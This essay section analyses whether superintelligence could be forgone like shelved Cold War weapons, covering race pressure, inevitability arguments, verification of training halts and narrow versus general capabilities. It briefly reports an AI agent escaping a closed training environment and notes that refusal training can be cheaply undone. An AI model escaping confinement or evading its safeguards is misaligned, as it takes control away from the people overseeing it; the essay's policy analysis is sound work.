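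Some strategists also see a military mission for AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, former Google chairman Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that a country with superintelligence might be able to dominate its rivals and even undermine their nuclear deterrents. They also expected rivals to foresee this and sabotage the project before it succeeded. A more convincing military mission would therefore give other countries more reason to stop anyone from carrying it out.

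OpenAI accepts its critics' most important premise. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether people could control superintelligence and whether anyone should find out by building it. Truman could approve a test in 1950 to learn whether the hydrogen bomb would work, but if MIRI is right, a failed test of control over superintelligence could leave no chance for another.

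The civilian missions also may not need superintelligence. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) recommends building powerful tools for particular jobs and avoiding systems that combine great intelligence with generality and independence. Hendrycks now wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He said that the leading companies other than Google had few people working on healthcare, and some had one or none, because their revenue comes from programming. If he is right, healthcare provides little of the money for building general systems, even though developers cite curing disease as a reason to build them.

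In the Cold War cases, the officials who gave up a weapon usually trusted another one to do its job. Narrow AI could similarly replace general-purpose AI in medicine. It is a less convincing substitute across all of science, because nobody can list in advance the discoveries a general system might make. It is no substitute for military use if a rival is building a general system, so a government that feared this might want a superintelligence for defense even if it used narrow tools in medicine.

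### The claim that AI is inevitable

Many people in the industry think the argument about missions hardly matters because someone will build the technology anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," but it gives reasons mainly for "undesirable." It argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that AI's benefits would be great. Those are arguments about what people should choose, and they would have little point if nobody had a choice.

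One historical argument against inevitability is that people have been wrong about it before. Edward Teller was right that someone would build the hydrogen bomb, but nobody built his 10,000-megaton one. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) describes inevitability as a story that technology leaders promote, in which superintelligence is coming and only they can protect humanity from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it down.

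Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the most developed reply in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They reject technological determinism, the view that a technology shapes its own future whatever people decide, and see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They argue that a new method has little effect until developers turn it into products and organizations change how they work. This process has taken decades with earlier technologies, and people make choices throughout it.

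However, their argument gives little support for shelving superintelligence, and they did not intend it to. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that drastic measures are necessary. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands and would rather make society more resilient. Their argument is strongest for capabilities that need an institution's cooperation, since an army, for example, can refuse to connect an AI system to its missiles. It is weaker for harmful capabilities that one person can use as soon as a model offers them. An attacker who can break an encryption method does not have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganize.

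The companies have recently shown that they can slow down by choice. OpenAI said it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost." *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones.

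These delays are evidence that competition leaves some room for choice. But a six-week delay by a company that intends to continue is not shelving, and Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Both companies also asked for shared rules so that careful developers would not fall behind, which suggests that they do not expect to hold back for long on their own.

Believing that superintelligence is inevitable can also help make it so. A company that expects its competitors to build it has a reason to build it first, and its efforts then give competitors evidence that they should expect the same of the company. A binding agreement could stop this, but only if each side could tell whether the others were complying.

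### Race pressure between the United States and China

Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His argument has the same form as Lewis Strauss's argument for the hydrogen bomb, and doubts about particular missions do not refute it.

Fear of a rival can grow even when the rival has no military program. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers, reacting to the board-game program AlphaGo, consistently treated the abilities of Google's laboratory as an extension of American state power. A government that sees commercial products this way will see a military race whenever another country's companies do well. Soviet leaders made a similar mistake when they overestimated the American radiological program and started their own.

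The argument for racing to build a superintelligence depends on whether people could control it, which is disputed. If they could, a rival with the only one could be very dangerous, so a government would have reason to hurry. If nobody could control it, the country that finished first would gain no advantage, and hurrying would only bring the disaster closer. A government that believed this would have no reason to race, but it would have a strong reason to stop everyone else, perhaps by force.

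Patell and Guest start from that danger. They worry that other countries might attack the United States to stop it from gaining overwhelming power through AI, and they ask how the United States could reassure those countries. What they call restraint differs from technological restraint because the United States could still build the powerful system, but would convince its rivals that it would not use the system to threaten their survival.

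They adapt a standard model from international relations to show why this is difficult. Suppose a country with overwhelming power would gain V by crushing its rivals, but promises not to and accepts a cost m to reassure them. If it incurs the cost immediately, regardless of what it does later, an aggressive government ends up with V − m if it attacks and −m if it holds back. Since V is positive, it attacks, and its rivals know this in advance. If it incurs the cost only when it breaks its promise, it gets V − m for attacking and 0 for holding back, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V.

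Overwhelming power would make V enormous, and ordinary penalties such as a damaged reputation would be too small, so Patell and Guest consider unusual ones. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today. They are more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which rivals are unsure whether overwhelming power is possible or whether the United States would abuse it. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war.

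The same reasoning applies to a promise not to build a system. A country that cancels an expensive AI project loses the money it has spent, but it could restart the project secretly, and its rivals would learn little from the loss. The promise is convincing only if others would notice a breach and penalize it.

### Could anyone see that a rival had stopped?

The pledge that Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi proposed in 1949 relied on other countries detecting a hydrogen bomb test. A company can test an AI model on its own computers without releasing anything into the air for other countries to detect. The public learned about the cryptographic weaknesses only because the companies and the government decided to reveal that they existed.

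Patell and Guest say a suspicious rival would have to check two claims. The first is that the advanced systems the rival knows about lack the dangerous ability or would reliably refuse to use it. The tools for checking this are at an early stage, and a company would not want the checks to reveal how its models work. Someone with a copy of a model can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The second claim is that the rival knows about every advanced system. Checking that might mean tracking large numbers of chips across a whole country to rule out secret data centers.

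Looking at buildings would only partly help to check compliance. AI Impacts points out that it soon becomes clear when someone in the United States is building a nuclear power plant, whereas a data center training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. But very large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, so an agreement covering only the largest runs would be easier to check than one covering particular abilities.

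OpenAI has proposed a limit on general ability. Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on thresholds for how capable AI may become relative to people, and to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. With such a limit, developers would not need to find and remove each dangerous by-product. But they can add abilities by training a model further on particular tasks without improving its perplexity. The proposal also has no first threshold, no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules.

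Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators continuing access to the companies, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the companies are keeping their commitments, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators. This could settle many of the doubts American companies have about one another. It is much harder to imagine American evaluators working inside a Chinese laboratory, or the reverse, and Amodei treats coordination with China as a separate step in which verification is a serious challenge.

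Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, thinks fully enforcing a ban on AI training would be worse than the problem. On the same conference panel as Hendrycks, he said a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state." That is a fair objection to a ban on all training, since a small model needs little equipment, but it is weaker against Hendrycks's proposal, which covers only the biggest training runs. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

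Even after a verified halt to training, an AI company would still have its earlier models, data and staff, and it could resume almost at once. China, by contrast, had to finish and test its neutron bomb before it could hold the design as a technology reserve.

### Two capabilities, four factors

Detailed help with making a dangerous virus is an example of a narrow capability, while a model substantially more capable than any now on sale is an example of a general one.

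| Factor | Help with making a dangerous virus | A more capable general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheap to leave out, with few customers lost | Very expensive, but sales of earlier models help to pay for it |
| Usability | Very poor: an attacker could not confine the disease | Good for many tasks, though control is uncertain |
| Doctrine | Against: a treaty bans biological weapons | Little needed, since each buyer finds its own uses |
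| Rivalry | Weak, unless a government suspects a secret program | Strong between companies and between countries |

All four factors favor leaving out the help with viruses. Most armed forces would not want it even for free, because an epidemic could spread to their own people. But the result isn't certain. AI Impacts gives Soviet research on biological weapons as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people considered unethical, and that research continued after the Soviet Union joined the treaty against it. Terrorists might also want to cause an epidemic, even if most armed forces would not. Still, a company that sells AI to the public has almost no reason to offer this ability.

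Most of these factors favor building a more capable general model. Cost would stop a developer only if investors lost confidence, and customers are already waiting. Rivalry is as strong as it was over the hydrogen bomb, and developers have a less convincing substitute than the United States had in 1949, when it already held a large stock of atomic bombs. Doubts about control are the best reason to hold back, but the people at risk from a general AI system have no veto like the one West Germany had over the neutron bomb.

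The two cases are also connected, because the general model may acquire the narrow ability as it improves. To forgo that ability, every developer would have to keep it out of each new model, whereas a weapon stays shelved if nobody works on it.

The ability to break widely used encryption falls between the two. It is narrow and could do great harm, but it has an obvious mission, since intelligence agencies want to read other people's messages. It also seems to come with skills that developers are selling. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by limiting who can see the findings and by adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They announced no plan to remove the ability, and they defended testing for it, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

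Hendrycks proposes pausing the development of general systems but not narrow ones, because he fears the general ones. Companies could keep selling their existing models while making them more secure, so the pause would limit which new abilities appear but leave existing ones in place.
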